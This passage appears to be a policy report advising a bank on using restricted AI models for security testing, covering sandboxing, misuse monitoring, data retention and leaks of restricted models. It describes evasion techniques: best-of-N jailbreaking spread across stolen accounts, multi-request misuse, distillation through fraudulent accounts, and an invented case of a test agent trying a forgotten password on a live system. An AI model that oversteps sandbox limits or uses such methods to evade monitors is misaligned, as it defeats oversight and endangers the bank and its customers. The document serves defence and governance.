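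| Settings | The same structure and options | Live passwords, keys and certificates |
| Data | Invented customers and payments in the real format | Customer records |
| Connections | Stand-ins that imitate the interbank network and the fraud check | Any route to the real services |
| Names | Invented names that staff have checked against the public internet | Real web addresses, and invented ones that belong to somebody else |
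| Staff tools | A separate test account | Email, chat, and the system that installs new code |

One of Anthropic's incidents began because a fictional company had the same name as a real website, which is why Bank A should check the names. Another began with a setup document that mentioned a software package that didn't exist, so the bank should also search the copied files for references to outside software.

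An agent working in the copy can't find flaws that exist only on the live system, such as a wrongly set permission. It may also report a flaw that the live system's other defences would stop an attacker from exploiting. A person has to confirm important findings, and any test on the live system needs its own approval.

The testers agree beforehand on what will stop the work. The job stops automatically if the agent connects, or tries to connect, to anything that isn't on the list. It also stops if the agent tries to create an outside account, contact someone outside the bank or change its own permissions. If the agent writes in its notes that a target may be real, it has to wait for the reviewer. The work continues if the agent finds a serious flaw in the copied code, because finding such flaws is the purpose of the job.

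The agent finds a password in an old script that the testers forgot to remove, and tries to log in to the live payments system. The attempt fails because the sandbox has no route there, and the blocked connection stops the job. The night staff cancel the agent's key and call the reviewer.

The reviewer shouldn't try the password, since that would be an unapproved login too. He asks the team that owns the payments system to check whether it is live and search the system's records for earlier use. If it is live, the team should replace it even if nobody has used it, because the agent's commands and their results go to the developer's servers in its prompts. The testers then remove the script, search the rest of the copy for similar ones and test the sandbox again before they restart the job.

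## Monitoring use without exposing confidential bank data

Bank A's sandbox guards against an AI agent that goes outside its limits, but not against a dishonest tester or a thief with a stolen login. To catch either, someone has to examine users' prompts and the model's answers. At a bank, these records contain source code, the locations of unpatched flaws and sometimes customers' details. Developers and their largest customers spent much of 2026 arguing about who should store the records and who may read them.

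### One request, a series and several accounts

A misuse classifier can check a single request while the model handles it and immediately block one that is obviously dangerous. In a chat, each request normally includes the earlier messages, so the classifier can check the conversation up to that point. It can check past conversations only if someone kept a copy.

In a hypothetical case, someone at Bank A asks the model on Monday to draft a polite message to the help desk about what staff should do if they lose a security key. On Wednesday he pastes in a rota and asks who is on duty on Sunday night. On Friday he asks for a short telephone script for an employee who has lost his key while travelling. Each request is ordinary office work, but together they look like preparation for tricking the help desk into resetting somebody's login.

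The requests would look the same if the user were preparing a drill to test the help desk. A series of requests can therefore raise a suspicion that no single request would, but often can't confirm or rule it out.

OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters a similar example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

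Some misuse shows up only when the developer compares several accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 works is about 92 per cent (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). An attacker with 50 stolen logins needs to send only ten from each. Ten refusals are not unusual for a security tester, so no single account would stand out.

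Real attackers also divide up their work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that an AI agent used in an operation against roughly 50 organisations delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Under ZDR, the developer can still run a classifier on every request and block some of them, but it then discards the text it would need to compare requests over time. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the consultancy Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. A developer could keep only a brief summary of each request, but its software would have to write that summary before later requests showed which details mattered. For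 example, "Drafted an email to the help desk" probably wouldn't seem worth a warning until a later request made it significant.

Comparisons over time matter more at the higher access tiers, where the developer has relaxed some of the blocks and relies more on detecting misuse afterwards.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that it couldn't monitor its strongest models properly under zero data retention (ZDR). From 9 June, when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it required all prompts to Mythos-class models and their answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that this overrode ZDR agreements that customers had already negotiated. The terms for other Claude models didn't change.

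Automated systems examine the stored text. Anthropic says that its staff can't read it by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as when the systems flag a conversation. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they open a conversation. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

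These protections help, but a log only records that someone read the text. It doesn't stop them from reading it, and another company still holds the text. If Bank A scanned its payments program with Mythos and needed six weeks to repair the flaws it found, Anthropic would hold a description of flaws that attackers could still exploit for the first 30 days.

A bank can limit how much data Anthropic stores by turning on retention only in the workspace where its testers use the restricted model. Its other workspaces keep zero data retention (ZDR). The testers' workspace can't have ZDR for any model, even older ones, so the bank shouldn't use it for unrelated work.

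Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why many firms that accepted the reason for the rule still couldn't use the models. To let another company store sensitive data, they had to notify all their own customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or information that could move a share price. If a bank is advising on a secret takeover, for instance, a reviewer at Anthropic is one more outsider who might learn of it.

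Customers worried about who would review their data, where it would be kept, and whether Anthropic's automated monitoring met their regulatory standards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* slightly oversimplifies these concerns by concluding that customers had objected only to the reviewer and never to review itself.

In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over multiple requests. Anthropic probably believes in the rule, since it was willing to risk losing customers over it, but that doesn't make 30 days the right period. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had never argued for that number in particular. If an attacker takes six steps a week apart, the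 record of the first will be gone by the time he takes the last.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

The week after that report, on 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks become visible only across several interactions, and acknowledged that its existing checks for zero data retention customers examine each interaction separately. But it disagreed that the developer had to hold the content.

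Under the new system, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated software checks the content for suspicious patterns. When it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can check its own records and choose to share the relevant text. The one stated exception is images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

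A bank would find it hard to check any of this. Software has to read unencrypted text to find a pattern in it, even if the stored copy is encrypted. The promise that no one at OpenAI can read the text therefore depends on where the software runs and who can change it.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two techniques that could help. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a machine that even the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation provides cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. (This is unrelated to the signed attestations that banks give when they apply.) With both, a bank could release its key only to a program it had examined. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the remaining challenges. An update replaces the program the bank examined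 with one it hasn't examined.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which techniques Private Safety Processing uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's main claim until it published the technical white paper promised for September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* said OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false alarms.

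Neither the paper nor any public notice that the September rollout had begun appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI may have told customers privately. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, named two early testers, Microsoft and Databricks, neither of which is a bank.

In late November, despite the delay, OpenAI was still offering zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. But unless Private Safety Processing is running for a given bank, OpenAI's checks there still cover one interaction at a time. Those checks would miss the three help desk requests, although the bank's data stays private.

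Metz also reports that OpenAI is in the early stages of testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while the model processes them.

### Anthropic's system and the bank security chiefs

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the 30-day record but lets customers store it in their own cloud accounts. Large banks had a good deal of influence on it through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC). The security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all belong to this group. Help Net Security reported that eight ARC members spent months designing EFS with Anthropic. Scott DePasquale, who runs ARC, said they had defined who holds the data and the keys, what automated review may see, and when a person may look.

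Anthropic didn't name the eight in its announcement. Wells Fargo was evidently involved in some way, since its security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the bank had helped shape the safeguards and got exactly what it asked for. Anthropic says it also talked to every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide.

This is good evidence that the design suits very large American banks, but weaker evidence that it suits a small bank with nobody on duty at night, which might prefer Anthropic's reviewers to read its alerts. Help Net Security similarly describes the more than 100 firms that Anthropic consulted as a self-selected group of large buyers.

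If Bank A used EFS, a tester's prompt and the model's answer would be saved in the bank's own storage, encrypted with the bank's keys, and temporary copies elsewhere would be deleted soon afterwards. Monitoring software would search the stored text for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities. When it found something, it would create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) says that a case gives the category of harm, the case's status and the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts, but none of their text. Bank A's security team would look up those transcripts, decide what had happened and report back to Anthropic.

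Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans. He didn't say how far apart they would be, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long a period the software considers at once, so a bank can't work out how slowly an attacker would have to move to avoid detection. Because the scans are occasional, Bank A shouldn't count on them to stop an agent that is straying from its task.

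Anthropic's role seems to have grown, or at least become clearer, between the announcement and the launch. In September, Anthropic said that flags would go directly to the customer, and Help Net Security wrote that nobody at Anthropic would read them. In November, Turow said that Anthropic would also get an alert, but without access to the related data.

### What banks can use now

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers in a public beta on 23 November. It works on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. The investment firm Bridgewater tested it beforehand with Salesforce and Stripe. Banks have to apply, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

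The 30-day rule applies until a bank has EFS, but Anthropic is temporarily exempting some customers. Those eligible can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic may withdraw the exemption, and its real-time classifiers still check every request.

The exemption doesn't mention any Mythos model. A bank might therefore have ZDR for the analysts who summarise reports with Fable, while Anthropic keeps everything the security team sends to Mythos. The bank has more need of ZDR for the security team's data, because a list of unpatched flaws is far more dangerous than most reports. But keeping that data makes sense for Anthropic, since Mythos has fewer safeguards.

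The designs differ mainly in who holds the content and who can act on an alert:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | In force | Public beta for eligible customers | In testing when last described |
| Where the content is | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google for customers of their AI services | In the bank's own cloud storage | On infrastructure the bank controls, or encrypted at OpenAI in a planned version |
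| Who holds the encryption keys | The company storing the content, though eligible customers can use their own | The bank | The bank |
| What the developer receives | The flagged conversations, if it stores them | An alert without prompts or answers | Category and severity |
| Who reads the alert | Approved reviewers at the company storing the content | The bank's security team | The bank; OpenAI decides on enforcement from the signal |
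| What happens on appeal | No separate procedure published | The bank reports its findings; no appeal procedure published | The bank may share content to contest a decision |

In September Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as three separate options. Bank A should make sure it has turned on all three, since keeping the data in its own storage might not by itself rule out review by Anthropic's staff.

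### Amazon Bedrock and the highest tiers

The rules on Amazon Bedrock have changed more than once. In June, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to turn on the data-sharing setting "provider_data_share". Three days later AWS withdrew the model because of the American export-control directive, but sharing stayed on for customers who had enabled it. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had turned on sharing for a whole account to restore the default of zero retention.

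For Fable 5.1, Bedrock uses a different setting, "aws_review", according to a copy of Amazon's launch post in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days, its staff may review them, and it doesn't have to share them with Anthropic. This may satisfy a bank that already trusts Amazon with its data, but not one that objects to any outsider reading it.

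According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for EFS have zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days as well. A bank that wants to hold the record itself from January therefore has only a few weeks to set up its storage and keys. On Bedrock and Google's equivalent service, the cloud provider runs the EFS monitoring, so the data never leaves the provider's environment.

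The arrangements for restricted models are less clear. Metz writes that EFS covers both Mythos and Fable, but Amazon's launch post refers only to Fable. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also requires by default that people can review safety flags. Anthropic may accept a bank's own staff as reviewers, but the bank should get that in writing before it moves its testers to EFS.

OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention Daybreak. Bank A has ten testers with Red, and it can't infer from a general promise of zero data retention that the same terms cover GPT-5.6-Cyber or GPT-6 Cyber. It should ask whether OpenAI keeps what those testers send and whether anyone compares their requests over time.

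### How many alerts a bank would have to review

As with refused applicants, most alerts will be false alarms. Suppose a very large bank has 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 20 are misuse. Monitoring that catches 95 per cent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other sessions would produce 19 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. These rates are invented because neither developer has published its own.

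The monitoring then catches 19 of the 20 cases and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,980 sessions. The bank gets about 1,019 alerts, of which fewer than 2 per cent are real. At 15 minutes each, they take some 255 hours a month, or the full working time of about two people. Improving the two rates has very different effects:

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Hours of review |
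|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | about 1,000 | 1.9% | 255 |
| Monitoring catches every case | 20 | about 1,000 | 2.0% | 255 |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 19 | about 100 | 16% | 30 |

Catching every case would add one true alert a month. Cutting false alerts by 90% would save 225 hours and might also help reviewers catch more misuse, because they make mistakes when tired. With about 53 false alerts for every true one, reviewers soon expect the next one to be harmless. If they wrongly dismiss one true alert in ten, the bank acts on about 17 of the 20 cases.

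The bank pays for this work under EFS, whereas the company that stores the data pays under the 30-day rule. Gogia said of OpenAI's system that ZDR has moved the burden of investigation rather than removed it. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and expects the cloud storage to cost customers very little, so reviewers' time will probably be the main expense for most banks.

Bank A is much smaller. If each of its 50 security staff has 200 sessions a month, the total is 10,000. At the same rates, that means about ten false alerts a month and one case of misuse every five months. One person could review a month's alerts in an afternoon.

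That estimate is too low if the monitoring often mistakes approved testing for an attack. EFS looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, and writing exploits is part of a Red tester's job. If the software flags 5 per cent of the ten testers' 2,000 sessions, those alone produce 100 alerts and 25 hours of work. Anthropic hasn't explained whether the monitoring takes a customer's access tier into account. If it doesn't, Bank A can save time by having testers register each job beforehand, with its targets and dates. A reviewer can then compare an alert with the register before reading the whole transcript. A match shouldn't close the case automatically, since a dishonest tester could register a job as cover.

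### Who should review alerts about a bank's own staff

A bank reviewing its own use of a model has several reasons to conclude that nothing is wrong. If it confirms misuse, it could lose access to the model, and under terms like those of OpenAI's August addendum, it could owe the developer for harm to others. The reviewer may also work with or for the person under suspicion. If Bank A's head of testing is misusing the model, he may be able to close the alert himself.

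The objection is strongest when the customer is an impostor who has passed the identity checks. He would receive the alerts about his own attacks, hold the transcripts in his own storage under his own encryption keys, and could report every case as an authorised test. Anthropic's separate alert is therefore important, even without the transcript text. Repeated warnings about a customer that joined last month would be a reason to suspend it first and ask for evidence afterwards. OpenAI can also act on its signal alone. However, an honest bank might lose access because of an alert that nobody at the developer could check.

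Banks reply that an outsider would often misread the evidence. A reviewer at Anthropic who saw the three help desk requests would reasonably be suspicious but have no good way to resolve the suspicion. Bank A's reviewer could check whether a drill was planned for Sunday and call the manager who approved it. The bank is also often the only party with the right to read the material. Anthropic accepts this argument and says that customers' own teams already have the training and clearance for such work. Even within a bank, though, someone cleared to read source code may have no right to read a lawyer's advice that a colleague pasted into a prompt.

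Banks also have long experience of monitoring their own staff. A bank is a likely victim when a thief steals a login, so it has good reason to investigate properly. It has less reason to do so when the misuse targets someone else, such as a competitor, because the bank bears little of the damage unless the developer or the victim finds out.

The banks' argument is convincing about who should read the transcripts but much weaker about who should close a case. Bank A could have its internal audit department review the alerts with a technical expert from outside the testing team, and require two people to agree before dismissing a serious alert. Alerts about the head of testing would then go to someone he doesn't manage.

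The developer could compare the alerts it receives with the outcomes the bank reports, but it would learn only slowly whether those reports were accurate. In the example of the very large bank, an honest reviewer who made no mistakes would still report 50 harmless cases in a row about 39 per cent of the time. A developer that treated such a run as a cover-up would often accuse an honest bank.

Internal audit could get a quicker answer by having a trusted employee send a series of harmless requests designed to set off an alert, without telling the reviewers, and seeing whether they investigate and report the alert. An outside auditor cleared by the bank to read the transcripts could also reopen a sample of closed cases. The auditor would give the developer a count of wrongly closed cases, and the confidential text would stay at the bank.

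## How unapproved people have reached restricted models

In the best-documented leak of a restricted model, a small group of AI enthusiasts reportedly got access to Claude Mythos Preview through a company that works for Anthropic, not through a bank or other customer. The group reportedly used the model from the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

### The April 2026 case

Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic responded the next day but neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had used Mythos. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company was looking into a report of unauthorised access through the environment of one of its third-party vendors, a small number of which help it develop its models. It had detected no breach beyond that environment and no damage to its own systems.

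Nearly everything else comes from Bloomberg, which relied on one person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) gives the fullest summary. The users belonged to a private online forum, and one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group worked out where to find Mythos by combining his credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI. They then used it regularly, but not for cybersecurity, reportedly because they didn't want Anthropic to notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

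The live demonstration is the strongest evidence because it suggests that the access still worked shortly before Bloomberg published. It can't show how many people had used the model or what they had asked it earlier. The claim that the group's intentions were harmless rests mainly on the source's word. Tech Brew (2026) attributes the claim about other models to a member of the group, who would have had reasons both to boast and to play down any misuse.

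Futurism wrote that Anthropic had found no evidence of unauthorised access to Mythos, whereas CBS News and SiliconANGLE reported only that it had found none beyond the supplier. The narrower version is closer to Anthropic's statement.

Accounts of the method also differ. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) emphasises an educated guess about the model's web address. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes an outside security executive who said the users reportedly just changed a model name. These accounts could all describe the same event, since guessing the address would be of little use without a working login.

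Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the unauthorized access to the breach at Mercor, which it traces to a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM. The article also repeats an allegation that LiteLLM had relied on fake security credentials from one of its suppliers. But according to Bloomberg, the Mercor data only helped the group locate the model. The data would probably not have been enough without the contractor's access.

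It isn't clear when the access ended. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that the group still had it. In June, Punto Informatico's *Anche la Cina ha avuto accesso a Mythos di Anthropic?* reported that Anthropic had discovered the group after two weeks and shut it out. That may be right, but the figure could also come from the two weeks between the announcement and Bloomberg's article.

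VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had revoked the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. As of early December, Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

### Which checks mattered in April

Most of the controls that developers demand of a bank had no bearing on this route:

| Check | Effect in the April case |
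|---|---|
| Identity and company checks | None, because nobody applied in a false name |
| Review of the customer's security | None, because the route didn't pass through a customer |
| The customer's logins, keys and network lists | None, because they protect only the customer's own account |
| Separate permission for each supplier employee and model | Would probably have stopped it |
| Supplier logins that work only on approved devices and networks | Would have made it harder for the contractor to share his access |
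| Misuse classifiers | Little, if the requests were as harmless as the source claimed |
| Comparing a supplier's use with its contract | Could have revealed it |

The most useful control would have been to limit each person at the supplier to a list of permitted models. The group reportedly had to work out where Mythos was, which suggests that nobody had assigned the contractor to it. If his login had worked only for the models he was evaluating, entering the right address would have produced an error. Underhill recommends addresses that are hard to predict, but this is weaker protection because anyone with a general login can use an address once it leaks.

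If the contractor did have permission to use Mythos, the list wouldn't have helped. Tying his login to a managed device would have kept his friends from logging in themselves, although he could still have typed their requests for them. Vetting and a contract can make this less likely, but no technical control fully prevents it.

Misuse classifiers detect dangerous requests, so they were badly suited to finding this group, whose members were, according to Tech Brew, building simple websites. A better warning would have been that this supplier was using this model at all. Anthropic hasn't explained what it monitored in the supplier's environment, so it's unclear whether it lacked the records or had them and didn't check them. Its statement referred to "a report claiming" unauthorised access, which suggests it learned of the group from journalists.

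Bank A could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it gives its contractors' firm a general login to its testing network, and one of the ten Red testers leaves a tool running there that can call the restricted model. The contractors aren't approved to use the model, but they could use it if they found the tool.

### Suspected Chinese access in June

In June, Albergotti cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House had imposed export controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026).

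The evidence for this is much weaker than for the April case. Fortune (2026) reported that nobody had explained why the government suspected it, and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. Punto Informatico added that the White House had not confirmed the report, and that its adviser David Sacks had publicly posted about ways around the models' safeguards without discussing China. Libertatea's *Anthropic acuză Alibaba că a copiat modelul său Claude* (2026) instead attributes the controls to officials' fear that Chinese military intelligence might use the models in future.

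According to Fortune's summary of the claim, the group had used a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that Amazon had discovered. This may not have involved a restricted account. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days before the controls, so a successful jailbreak of Fable might have given someone some of Mythos's abilities without any approval, which vetting customers doesn't prevent.

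### False accounts, resale and theft

The other documented cases mostly concern ordinary models, but several of the methods would also work against the checks on banks.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* puts the total at about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (TweakTown, 2026).

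These are Anthropic's allegations, and Libertatea reported that Alibaba had not immediately responded to a request for comment. If the June figures are right, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges in 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so the developer would have to detect the campaign by noticing what the accounts had in common. Anthropic disclosed more extraction campaigns on 10 September, along with a suspected Russian espionage operation, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* puts Alibaba's training queries at 151 million. A developer that finds such a campaign can close the accounts but may have little chance of getting anything back. TechInformed reported that independent legal analysts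 see only limited legal tools against this kind of extraction.

Resellers use many of the same methods to serve ordinary customers. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes "transfer stations", services that pass Chinese users' requests to Claude from abroad for as little as 10 per cent of the official price. Qian found that each new control, from phone numbers to live selfies, led to a new business in getting around it. Tom's Hardware reports that the sellers recruited real people in poorer countries to show their faces and documents. Remote identity checks can't detect these paid stand-ins.

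Company checks have a similar weakness. Resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign enterprise contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, according to DT Next, which relays reporting that began with The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. There is no sign that any of these companies has obtained a restricted model. Such a company would find it harder to get Red Team Access than Defense Access, which requires much less evidence.

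Buyers of resold access can't be sure they are getting the model they paid for. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany audited 17 resale services and found that many substituted other models. The model one service sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 per cent on a medical test, while the real model scored almost 84 per cent. An advertisement for cheap access to Mythos is therefore weak evidence that Mythos has leaked.

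The evidence on theft is less specific. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* reports that some participants in an online discussion claimed resellers open accounts with stolen payment details, but they gave no evidence of how common this is. There appears to be no public case of a criminal using a key or login stolen from a bank to reach a restricted model. Such incidents may have happened without becoming public, because banks and developers rarely have to publish them.

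The cases compare as follows:

| Route | Documented case | Kind of model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider at a supplier | April 2026 group | Restricted | Fairly strong that access occurred, weak on its extent |
| Suspected foreign access | June 2026 claim about a China-linked group | Restricted, or possibly the public version | Weak |
| False accounts in bulk | Campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February, June and September 2026 | Ordinary, as far as is known | Detailed figures, nearly all from Anthropic |
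| Resold access | Transfer stations and shell companies | Ordinary | Strong that the market exists, uncertain on its size |
| Stolen payment details | Claims by participants in an online discussion | Ordinary | Weak |
| Insider at a bank | None known | – | – |

### Signs of a leak

A bank knows who its staff are and what they are working on, while a developer can compare many customers. Each will therefore notice different signs:

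| Sign | Who is likely to see it first | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Use from an unlisted network | Either | A tester is travelling, or an office has changed its connection |
| Requests under a departed contractor's login | The bank | A scheduled job still uses his key |
| A supplier using a model outside its contract | The developer | Someone extended the work without updating the records |
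| One login active in two distant places | Either | The bank's remote-access software hides the real location |
| Simple work, such as websites, on an expensive restricted model | The bank | A new user is trying it out |
| Many accounts with the same payment details or working pattern | The developer | A company is enrolling its staff |
| Screenshots or offers of access on a forum | An outsider | The seller is passing off a cheaper model |

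Based on Bloomberg's account, the April group would have shown the third and fifth signs, neither of which depends on a dangerous request. Bank A can look for the fifth sign by checking a few sessions a month, including some that caused no alert, against its list of approved jobs.

### What to do first

In an invented example, Bank A notices on Monday that a tester's API key sent 400 requests over the weekend from an address in another country. The tester was at home and knows nothing about them.

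The bank should cancel the key at once, end the tester's open sessions and stop any agent still running under his name. Each further request could produce another exploit, so the bank should not leave the intruder connected to watch him, as investigators sometimes do. The bank should also look for new keys or users created from the same account. It should disable the account rather than delete it, because deletion may remove evidence.

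Cancelling access interrupts less work if the bank can separate its users. If all ten testers share one key, cancelling it stops all ten. Anthropic had the same problem on a much larger scale in June, when the American directive required it to cut off foreign nationals. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports that the company had about 90 minutes, couldn't immediately separate the affected users, and shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Some firms kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

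Bank A should call the developer next, before it knows everything that happened. It should give the times, the network address and the key's identifier, but not the key itself. The developer can then check whether the same address appears in other customers' accounts, which the bank cannot do. If a contractor or supplier was involved, the bank should also tell that person's firm, unless it suspects that whoever would take the call is responsible.

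In the same call, the bank should ask the developer to preserve its records. If Anthropic's 30-day rule had existed in April, text from 7 April would have been deleted in early May, so someone who discovered the leak on 21 April would have had 16 days to save the first day's record. With zero data retention (ZDR), the developer may have nothing to save, and the bank would have to rely on its own copies, login records and the tester's laptop.

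Someone then has to read what the intruder asked and what the model answered. If the answers describe flaws in Bank A's payments program, repairing those flaws is more urgent than finding the thief. If they contain a working exploit for another company's software, that company needs a warning. If the intruder only used the model to build a website, the bank still has to find out how he got the key, because the next person to use it may have a different purpose.

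### Whether leaky restriction is worthwhile

Critics of the controlled release had a good case after April. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that it had failed at its weakest link before the model's abilities became an issue. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies had probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

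The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. If 3,000 people have access and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). With 300 people it is about 26 per cent. The 0.1 per cent rate is invented, and the calculation treats each person's chance of leaking as independent, but a programme that keeps adding members will probably have a leak eventually. The number of people with access is also larger than the customer list suggests, because it includes suppliers' staff.

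Lindner concluded that if a random online forum could get access, China already had it. That is possible, but the April case is weak evidence for it, because the forum happened to include someone with a suitable job. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit such a person and would probably hide it better, but nobody has published evidence that one has succeeded.

The Next Web wrote that the leak undermined the logic of restriction "without entirely defeating it". One reason is that the group never had a copy of the model, so Anthropic could shut them out. The group also reportedly avoided offensive work for fear of detection, so monitoring may have limited what they did even though it failed to find them.

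Delay also gives defenders time. Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity between April and late May, according to Anthropic figures in IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. But finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it before attackers get a comparable tool, so Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox are better evidence of a benefit than the larger totals.

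How much restriction helps depends largely on who would do the harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a public release would give a model to 10,000 criminals, each with a 0.1 per cent chance a month of carrying out a serious attack. Over six months that makes 60 attacks. A leaky restriction that lets in only 20 of them would reduce the expected number to 0.12. Now add one state-backed team that gets the model either way and carries out three attacks, each 20 times as damaging as a criminal's:

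| | Public release | Leaky restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by criminals | 60 | 0.12 |
| Attacks by the state-backed team | 3 | 3 |
| Total damage, with one criminal attack as the unit | 120 | about 60 |

Restriction prevents 95 per cent of the attacks but only half of the damage. If the state team's attacks were 200 times as damaging, restriction would prevent less than a tenth of the total damage. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for the most capable attackers, who are also the most likely to get past the checks. Ordinary criminals are a daily problem for banks, and limiting how many get access is worth a good deal even when a few get in.

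The advantage shrinks as other models catch up. In June the Chinese security company 360 announced two tools that it claimed had matched Mythos, Libertatea reported, citing Reuters. If 360 or a rival makes such a tool freely available, criminals won't need to steal a bank's login.

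## What banks and their supervisors must check in turn

While applying for access, Bank A has to vet the developer, which can lose the bank's list of unpatched flaws, change the model overnight or withdraw it. If any of these happens, the bank's supervisor will ask why the bank relied on that developer and how it planned to manage without it.

### The rules on outside suppliers

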